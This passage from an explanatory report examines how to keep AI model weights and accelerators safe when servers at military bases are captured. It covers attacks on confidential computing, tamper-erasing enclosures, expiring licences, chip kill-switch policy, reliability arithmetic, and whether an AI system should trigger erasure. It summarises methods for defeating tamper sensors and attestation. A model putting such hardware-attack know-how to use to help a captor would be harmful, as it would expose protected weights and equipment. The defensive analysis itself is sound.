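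The newest of the four, DDRop, makes the memory ignore selected updates, so the processor keeps using old data. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used this to read another user's virtual machine on an Intel server. They also got a virtual machine with a back door to pass attestation as a trusted one. Intel's processors have an optional stricter mode. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the forged attestation worked in both modes, but reading another user's machine worked only in the default mode.

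Some recent attacks need no equipment. *Mior* (2026) describes software that lets the operator of an AMD server read protected memory or forge attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected virtual machines as the data passes through an AMD processor. Makers can often fix such flaws with updates, and headquarters can withhold the model key from a server that reports old firmware. But this precaution fails if the flaw also lets the captor forge the report.

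### What a captor could do with these attacks

A captor who seizes a running server would normally have to shut it down to fit an interposer. The shutdown clears the weights from memory, so the captor would have to get headquarters to send the model key again. Interposers are therefore most dangerous when fitted before the weights arrive, for example while the server is in transit. SKYFALL may be the greater threat to a server seized while running, because it needs only control of the software.

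After a shutdown, a captor can forge attestation to make the server look healthy, so headquarters has to learn of the capture in some other way. Suppose the forgery takes 45 minutes to prepare, about as long as WireTap took. Headquarters can cancel the server's access in time if it hears of the raid within ten minutes. But if it mistakes the loss of contact for an ordinary communications failure and waits two hours, the captor has 75 minutes to request the key.

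One captured server can also endanger others, because the captor can use a stolen attestation key to make any computer pass as trusted. He could then set up his own machine and request models that the captured base never had. Chuang and colleagues suggest that owners keep a list of the individual processors they trust, or require proof that a server is in a secure building. An army could easily keep such a list and remove a processor when its base stops reporting. Proof of location is less useful to an army because the enemy may capture a secure forward base within hours.

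Attestation alone does not prove location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into diversion attacks, in which a user checks a genuine server but sends data to a different, malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented these attacks.

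### Sealing the accelerator in an enclosure

If the memory and its connections were inside an enclosure that erases its keys when opened, a captor could not fit an interposer without triggering the erasure. The best-known proposal of this kind for AI chips is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set out as a way for governments to check that AI developers obey agreed rules. It has to work even if the chip's holder wants to defeat it, so its designers face nearly the same problem as an army that may lose a server.

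*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each accelerator sits in an enclosure with all its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can enforce rules about what the accelerator does. Several accelerators could also share one enclosure. If sensors detect tampering, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs attestation reports. The circuit could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing many microscopic fuses on it. Nobody can trigger the circuit remotely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building the hardware into new accelerators and adding it to existing ones.

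*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists enclosures alongside less intrusive ideas, such as recording a data center's network traffic. Such recording may help inspectors check what a cooperating company is computing, but it does not protect a server that someone has carried away.

So far, the public evidence for sealed AI hardware consists mostly of designs and tests of separate parts. The reflector panel that Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested in 2025 came closest to protecting a whole computer, but it failed to detect about one needle in five. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a skilled team attacks a sealed accelerator running at full power.

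### Heat, cables, repairs and size

**Heat** is the hardest problem for a sealed accelerator. A Blackwell accelerator can use about 1,000 watts, more than 30 times the limit that Götte and Scheuermann calculated for a processor under a thick layer of resin. Even a thin mesh gets in the way. Suppose a plastic mesh 0.1 millimetres thick covers a metal plate 10 centimetres square, which spreads the accelerator's heat. Plastic conducts about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so the mesh adds

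0.0001 m ÷ (0.2 W/(m·°C) × 0.01 m²) = 0.05 °C per watt,

or 50 °C at 1,000 watts. That is most of the temperature difference that a cooling system has to work with. A designer could instead make a liquid-cooled metal plate part of the wall, with no mesh over it, but would then need another way to detect someone drilling through the plate.

**Cables** have to pass through the wall, and each opening is a gap in the mesh. Eight accelerators use about 8,000 watts, which at 54 volts requires about 150 amperes and thick copper conductors. A large enclosure has an advantage because the links between the accelerators stay inside it. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10 to 13 percent loss in training speed to encrypting the traffic between accelerators, so an owner who trusted the enclosure enough to leave that traffic unencrypted would avoid the loss.

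**Repairs** favour small enclosures. As an invented example, suppose 5 percent of accelerators fail each year and nobody can reopen a sealed unit. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, the owner loses 5 percent of them a year. If eight share one, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34 percent,

and each failure costs the owner all eight, so he loses about a third of his accelerators a year. He could avoid most of this loss with an enclosure that erases only keys, because an authorised workshop could open it, replace the faulty part and load new ones. An enclosure that blows fuses makes every false alarm permanent. Power supplies, pumps and fans should be outside the enclosure in any case, where a soldier can replace them.

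A larger mesh is harder to build and monitor. A server measuring 45 by 35 by 80 centimetres has a surface of about 1.6 square metres. Covering it with tracks spaced 0.3 millimetres apart takes more than five kilometres of track, and a break anywhere sets off the alarm. If all the track were one circuit, bypassing a 5-millimetre square would change the resistance by only about 0.0016 percent. Dividing the mesh into 160 panels, each 10 centimetres square, would raise the change to 0.25 percent, as in Götte and Scheuermann's example, but the monitor would then have 160 circuits to watch.

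Encryption is easier to extend to large systems than a mesh is. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a whole Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 connected accelerators. A mesh around the rack would have to let technicians in and out, and a mesh around each accelerator would mean cooling 72 separate enclosures. For a forward base, a sealed unit with one or two accelerators of moderate power seems much more practical than either kind of rack.

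### Three different aims

An owner may want to keep the weights secret, stop the captor from using the chips, or hide the chip's design. Few measures do all three:

| Measure | Keeps the weights secret | Stops use of the chips | Hides the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing with the model key at headquarters | Yes, unless the captor breaks it or obtains the key | No | No |
| Enclosure that erases keys | Yes, if it detects the intrusion in time | Only if the chip can't start without an erased secret | Delays the captor |
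| Enclosure that also blows fuses | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, once it detects an intrusion | Delays the captor |
| Licence that expires | No | Yes, unless the captor bypasses the check | No |
| Thorough physical destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the fragments are small enough |

A captor can still use hardware that has confidential computing, because whoever operates the machine can turn the feature off. The accelerator clears its memory when it resets, and the captor can then load his own model. Losing the accelerators may matter more to the owner than losing a commercial model that is already out of date.

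The design is the hardest of the three to protect because it is the physical layout of the chip. According to a 2025 talk at Security BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, an adversary with enough time to image a chip can obtain its design for copying or for planning further attacks. Hiding the design makes sense for a chip that only the military has, but it achieves little for accelerators that anyone can buy, since a rival government can get one more easily from a dealer.

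### Disabling chips from a distance

An owner could also stop a captor from using a chip by switching it off remotely. In the simplest design, the chip shuts down when it receives a signed command, but a captor can block the command by unplugging the network cable.

A chip with an expiring licence stops unless it regularly receives a fresh signed permission, so cutting the connection does not help the captor. The guarantee processor in a FlexHEG enclosure could enforce this. If licences last seven days and headquarters renews them daily, captured chips stop within a week of the last renewal. A base that loses contact can keep using its model for at least six days, but then loses it too, perhaps during a siege, when it needs the model most. A one-day licence would give the captor less time but leave the base far more vulnerable to jamming.

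The public dispute is about controls built into the chips that Nvidia sells. Some American politicians and policy researchers want these controls so that chips smuggled into China are less useful there. A chip that stops working for unauthorized users is hardly worth smuggling, and the exporting government would not have to trust every dealer who handles it.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's objection to kill switches in an August 2025 blog post, arguing that hackers or hostile governments could learn to use them. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption device with built-in access for officials, in which researchers found flaws. Reber accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls them. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not buy chips that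 the US government can turn off.

The security argument depends on how likely an attacker is to gain control of the switch. Suppose a million chips have a switch that disables 500 stolen chips a year. If the chance that an attacker gains control of it is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is 1,000 chips a year, twice the number of stolen chips disabled. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 100. Nobody has a reliable figure for this chance. The expected loss also understates the danger, because an attacker would disable all million chips at once and could choose to do it at the start of a war.

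Reber's objection is much stronger against a single switch that controls every chip Nvidia sells than against a switch that an army installs in its own servers. The army can use a different signing key for each base, so a thief who steals one key can disable only that base's servers. FlexHEG's self-contained tamper response avoids the objection because nobody can trigger it remotely, but it does not stop a captor who uses the chip without opening the enclosure.

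The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would require companies to track the location of advanced chips through inspections, the companies' own statements, or signals from the chips. In mid-November 2026 it was still not law, but it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might include in the annual defense authorization act.

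The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying that the representatives "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the journalists who asked.

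Nvidia has since taken steps of its own towards tracking its chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December, shortly before Nvidia's chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress, that the company would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The providers will have to run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software and accept on-site inspections, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

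A captor can defeat a location signal by disconnecting the chip, and the chip would keep working. But the loss of the signal is also a warning. If someone must speak to the base before headquarters sends a model key to any server whose signal has stopped, a captor who disconnects the chip also loses access to the weights.

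## Estimating how reliable protection would be

A claim that sensors, enclosures and expiring keys make equipment safe from capture means little unless the owner says which secret they protect, from whom, for how long, and how many units he expects to lose. He can then estimate the probability that the protection will work by separating the parts that must all work from those that can back each other up. The percentages in this section are invented unless they come from a named source.

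### Steps that must all succeed

Suppose a server at a forward base holds an encrypted AI model and erases its secrets when someone opens the case. Four things have to go right:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| A sensor detects the opening | 95% |
| The erasing circuit has power | 99% |
| The circuit clears every copy of the key and the weights it can reach | 95% |
| Nobody has left another copy of the key nearby | 90% |

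If each figure is the chance that a step succeeds when the earlier ones have, the chance that all four do is

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 80 percent.

The captor gets the weights from one server in five, even though no single step looks bad. The owner gains most by improving the weakest step. If a thorough search for spare keys raised the last figure to 99 percent, the total would rise to 88 percent, whereas a better battery would add less than one percentage point.

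If the enemy captures ten such servers, the chance that the protection works on all of them is 0.804¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If all ten contain the same model, the protection must work on every server, because the enemy needs only one copy. For a 90 percent chance of keeping the model from the enemy, the protection would have to work about 99 percent of the time on each server, which requires each step to work about 99.7 percent of the time.

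### Layers of which one is enough

Now suppose that a captor who gets through the enclosure without triggering the erasure finds only encrypted memory, and has to break that protection too. If the enclosure fails in 5 percent of captures and the memory encryption in 10 percent, and they fail independently, both fail in

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent.

The owner can tell a step from a layer by asking whether the captor would get the secret if that part alone failed. If so, the part is a step, however many backups surround it. For example, suppose an erasure can be started by either a sensor that fails 5 percent of the time or an operator's switch that fails 10 percent of the time. The erasure then fails to start only 0.5 percent of the time. But both triggers rely on the same erasing circuit, so the circuit is a step. If it works 95 percent of the time, the whole arrangement works 94.5 percent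 of the time, and even a perfect third trigger could not raise this above 95 percent.

### When one cause defeats both layers

The 0.5 percent figure is correct only if the enclosure and the encryption fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that in 2 percent of captures a single cause, such as extreme cold, defeats both, and that these cases are already counted in the 5 and 10 percent failure rates. The chance of losing the secret rises to about 2.2 percent, more than four times the original estimate. If everything that defeats the enclosure also defeats the encryption, the chance is 5 percent and the encryption adds no protection.

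Tamper sensors often share a chip with the secrets they guard. *NonSense* (Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on the sensors in FPGAs, chips that buyers can configure after manufacture and that are common in defence equipment. In one attack, called Chypnosis, the attacker lowers the supply voltage so quickly that the chip's clock stops before the circuit can erase anything, even if the sensor has already raised the alarm. The memory keeps its contents. Another attack cools the chip with liquid nitrogen. On one of the chips tested, the temperature readings stopped updating while the cooling continued, leaving a plausible but outdated number.

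Cetin and colleagues also aged a chip artificially for 535 hours, at 85 °C and 20 percent above its normal voltage. The output of one type of sensor fell by 44 percent, mostly in the first 100 hours. The chip's built-in thermometer gave an invalid reading, equivalent to −273.15 °C, from 36 hours onwards, and the researchers saw no alarm. The conditions were much harsher than normal use, and the researchers did not test whether ageing made an attack easier. But the results suggest that a sensor calibrated in the factory may not work the same way years later. Units of the same age may also drift together, which would make their failures less independent than the calculation for ten servers assumes.

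Nuclear engineers have measured shared causes for decades, because power stations rely on duplicate pumps and generators. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes a simple model in which a fraction β of a component's failures also disable its partner. If each component fails with probability Q, both fail with probability

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a common-cause failure parameter of about 1.1 percent for pairs of one kind of motor-driven pump, and about 3.5 percent for failures with environmental causes, such as heat or vibration.

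Even a β of 1.1 percent greatly raises the joint risk when each layer is reliable. Two layers that each fail once in 1,000 captures would, if independent, fail together once in a million. With β at 1.1 percent, they fail together about 12 times in a million, nearly always from a shared cause. Making each layer ten times more reliable would then reduce the joint risk by a factor of only about 11, instead of 100. β could be far higher for a captured device than for a pump, because a captor will deliberately look for a single condition that defeats both layers.

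Two layers bought from different companies can still fail for the same reason. The NRC notes that equipment from different manufacturers may have the same design and probably shares an environment and maintenance practices. In 1998, the packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, though the plant had both types so that one could replace the other.

Software has the same problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. Each version was very reliable, but several failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

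People can also reduce two layers of protection to one. Banks used to split the master key for a security module between two or three managers so that no one person could copy it. Anderson recalls in the 2020 edition of his textbook *Security Engineering* that managers often handed all the parts to the visiting engineer to save trouble. An insider such as John Walker, who sold keys directly, bypasses every enclosure and destruction drill.

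### How many tests a percentage needs

*FTS Commonality*, a standard for US test ranges from the Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center, requires systems for destroying rockets that stray off course to have a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. A system must still work after any single failure, and each of its duplicate halves normally has its own power source. Designers must separate the halves physically so that the same event doesn't damage both.

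Testing alone could hardly prove such a figure. If n tests produce no failures, they support a reliability R with 95 percent confidence when

Rⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Demonstrating 99.9 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 tests without a failure, and demonstrating 90 percent takes 29. TRMC therefore accepts compliance with its design rules, component tests, and preflight checks of the whole system as sufficient evidence.

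The owner of sealed AI servers is in a worse position. A realistic test may ruin an expensive server, and five tests without a failure support a reliability of only 55 percent. The tests also cover only the attacks the testers thought of. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research needs, found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. Anyone who claims that such a server's protection is 99.9 percent reliable can't have run enough tests to support the figure, so they should be able to show design rules as strict as the rocket engineers'.

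### False alarms and provoked erasures

Protection that acts automatically will sometimes act by mistake. If an army has 10,000 devices and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of erasing itself needlessly, it will lose the use of ten a year on average.

The owner can trade false alarms against missed attacks by fitting a second sensor. Suppose each sensor misses 5 percent of attacks and the two fail independently:

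| Rule for erasing | Missed attacks | Needless erasures a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 5% | 10 |
| Either of two sensors | 0.25% | About 20 |
| Both sensors must agree | 9.75% | Almost none |

The yearly average can also mislead, because one cause can set off many false alarms at once. Anderson says that an aircraft hold can get as cold as −40 °C, and that some security modules his team bought on eBay did not work when they arrived. An army that flies 500 cold-sensitive units to a war in one unheated hold could lose them all on the same day, after years with few false alarms.

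An enemy may cause erasures on purpose, without capturing anything, and can choose a moment when the owner badly needs the equipment. In March 2026, attackers struck the medical technology company Stryker. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that they appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a service for managing a company's devices, to order a remote wipe of everything connected to it. The attack erased tens of thousands of employees' devices without malicious software, according to *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026). An army that accidentally erased ten devices a year would take thousands of years to erase as many.

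On a battlefield, shelling might set off vibration sensors. The radio-based monitor that Staat and colleagues designed must treat even a temporary loss of power as tampering, much as IBM's cards treat a nearly flat battery, so an enemy could erase such a device by cutting the electricity until its backup battery ran out. The owner can limit the harm from false alarms by making the erasure reversible. An enemy who provokes one then only delays the base while headquarters verifies the situation and sends a new key, which might take two hours. If the device instead responds to tampering by blowing fuses, the enemy can destroy the server just by provoking a false alarm.

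### Commanded, automatic and expiring triggers

The owner also has to choose what starts the erasure:

| Trigger | What it needs | How a captor defeats it | Likely cause of a false erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command from a person | Someone who knows of the capture and can reach the device | Surprises the staff or blocks the signal | A mistake or stolen login |
| Automatic sensor | A working sensor and power | Avoids the sensor or stops the circuit | Cold, shock or a fault |
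| Key that expires unless renewed | A reliable timer, and a headquarters that stops renewing | Keeps the renewals coming or stops the timer | A long loss of contact |

A remote command is the easiest protection to block. Some early satellite television companies gave each customer a card that opened every channel, then broadcast messages cancelling the channels the customer had not paid for. Anderson describes how people blocked these messages with a device fitted between the card and the decoder.

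A captor can't stop a key from expiring by blocking the signal, but can attack the timer. In 2016 the Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov got around the limit of ten wrong PINs on an iPhone by copying the contents of its memory chip, making about six guesses, and then restoring the original contents, which gave him a fresh set of attempts. A device that records its expiry date in a removable memory chip may be open to the same attack. A timer that depends on the chip's main clock would also stop if a captor used the voltage attack that Cetin and colleagues describe. The timer therefore needs its own clock and power, inside whatever enclosure protects the key.

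Its other weakness is an ordinary communications failure. In May 2017, officials correctly followed their procedure when they ended the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after ground equipment briefly lost contact with it, although the rocket itself was sound. It had been on course for orbit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). SpaceNews reported that a contractor had misconfigured the equipment.

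How often a base would lose its key this way depends on the expiry period. Suppose the base loses contact 12 times a year for six hours on average, that the lengths of these gaps follow an exponential distribution, and that headquarters renews the key continuously while the link works. The expected number of needless expiries a year is then

12 × e^(−T/6),

where T is the expiry period in hours. With a 12-hour period the base loses its key 1.6 times a year. With 24 hours it does so about once in four and a half years, and with 48 hours about once in 250 years. An enemy who jams the link for three days makes all these figures irrelevant. TRMC allows some vehicles to act on a lost signal only if two separate radio links fail, and a base could copy this, but one jammer might block both.

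The three triggers suit different moments, so an owner might well use them together. Staff can erase the key before the captor arrives, a sensor can erase it if he opens the case before they do, and the expiry covers a server that he carries off unopened. The triggers back each other up only to the extent that their circuits and power supplies are separate, and each one adds its own false alarms.

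### Whether an AI system would do better than a crew

Some of the worst losses came from human confusion, so it is tempting to give the job to an AI system that watches the base and erases the secrets itself. The argument has three premises:

1. Crews lose secrets because they hesitate, panic or have not practised.
2. An AI system does not panic or forget its drill.
3. It can erase a key at once.

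It would therefore protect captured equipment better than a crew does.

The history supports much of the first premise. For example, the EP-3's crew could barely hear each other, and some did not know they were landing. But crews also lost secrets because they were carrying too much secret material, and software cannot shred documents or throw them overboard.

The third premise is true of an AI system, but also of a switch and a simple circuit. An AI system could add judgement, such as the ability to tell a raid from a power cut or an intruder from a technician. Its advantage over a crew therefore depends mainly on whether that judgement is good, and on four other conditions.

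**The AI system has to notice the capture.** A soldier at a forward base can see the enemy come through the gate, but an AI system has only its cameras, sensors and messages. A sensor can fail while its output still looks normal, as the frozen temperature readings in the cooling experiments show. More sensors help if they don't all depend on the same cable or clock.

**The AI system needs power.** A small battery can run an erasing circuit, but not a server whose accelerators use thousands of watts. If the attackers cut the electricity first, the AI system may stop before it decides whether to erase. A simple circuit then has to take over, so the protection can be no more reliable than that circuit.

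**It must not be deceived.** A captor who controls the cameras and network can hide a real raid by replaying the previous day's footage and sending ordinary messages, or he can stage a false raid. People can be deceived too, as the captain of the Hobart was in 1914. But if the enemy has already captured one copy of the AI system, he can try thousands of deceptions on it in private and restore it after each failure. The consistency that makes the second premise attractive also means that a trick that works on one copy will probably work on every other copy with the same software, whereas different crews make different mistakes.

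**An owner has to trust an AI system before letting it decide to destroy equipment.** Navy plans name the people who may order destruction because a needless order would destroy useful equipment. An AI system with the same authority gives the enemy another way to provoke an erasure. The owner could limit the system to reversible steps, such as locking the server or erasing a key that headquarters also holds, and leave the destruction of chips to people.

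A rough comparison shows that the AI system's resistance to deception matters most. If a crew notices a capture 99 percent of the time, decides soon enough 70 percent of the time, and erases everything correctly 85 percent of the time, it succeeds in 59 percent of captures. If the AI system detects 90 percent of captures, has power in 95 percent of those, avoids deception in 80 percent of the remainder, and then almost always erases correctly, it succeeds in 68 percent. But if the enemy finds a reliable trick and the 80 percent falls to 40, the AI system succeeds in only 34 percent, far less often than the crew.

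If either the crew or the automatic system can start the erasure and their failures are independent, erasure succeeds in about 87 percent of captures at the original figures. This is a fair reason to add an automatic system to a crew, but it doesn't justify replacing the crew, particularly where the enemy may already have a copy of the system to practise on.

### The case that protection can be good enough

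Ross Anderson spent decades breaking security hardware, so his praise for some of it is persuasive. In the 2020 edition of *Security Engineering*, he writes that the best modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack. From 2000 to 2005, he and his students tried hard to break the hardware of IBM's 4758 and never found a way.

A module like this has to protect only a short key, and the protection doesn't need to last for years if the owner can replace that key within a day. Engineers can also reduce shared-cause failures. Ma and colleagues show that US nuclear plants recorded about 33 such failures a year between 1997 and 2001 but about three a year between 2017 and 2020. On this view, an owner can make capture an acceptable risk by designing the module carefully and limiting what it has to protect.

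Anderson and a colleague also found that a programmer with access to the 4758's host computer could send the module a series of permitted commands that made it leak PINs or keys. The hardware certificate did not cover the banking software. A captor who seizes a working module and its host computer may therefore not need to open the enclosure.

### The case that lasting possession defeats it

The opposing argument is that the reliability of protection changes over time. In 1996, Anderson and Kuhn concluded that "trusting tamper resistance is problematic", after finding weaknesses in a processor that a government signals agency had described as the most secure generally available. Single chips later improved, and by the second edition of his textbook Anderson thought that breaking one might take a year and more than a million dollars, with no certainty of success. In the 2020 edition he wrote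 that attackers were catching up again, and he expected the cost of cloning a smartcard to fall to tens of thousands of dollars or perhaps less.

He had a personal reason for caution because he had advised the chip maker Actel on the design of the ProASIC3 in 2001. The chip had defences against every attack its designers knew about, but Skorobogatov later read its AES keys from the faint light that transistors give off when they switch, using a detector sold to amateur astronomers. In 2018 Skorobogatov also used acid and masking to expose a battery-powered chip inside a protective web of wires while the circuit was still running. A captor can wait for a better method to be developed after the defenders have finished their design and the equipment has left the factory.

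Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance that someone invents a way into a captured device. A secret that has to last one year is lost with a probability of 5 percent. For one that has to last 20 years, the probability is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

Both cases are sound, but they apply to different situations. Time helps the captor if the secret is still inside the device, behind a coating, a mesh or a chip's own defences. It helps him much less if the device finished erasing its key, because even better microscopes cannot recover a key that left no trace. He would then have to break the cipher or find another copy of the key. An owner who has to protect a secret for decades should therefore put most of his effort into making sure that the erasure finishes, and use the casing to delay the captor for the fraction of a second it needs.
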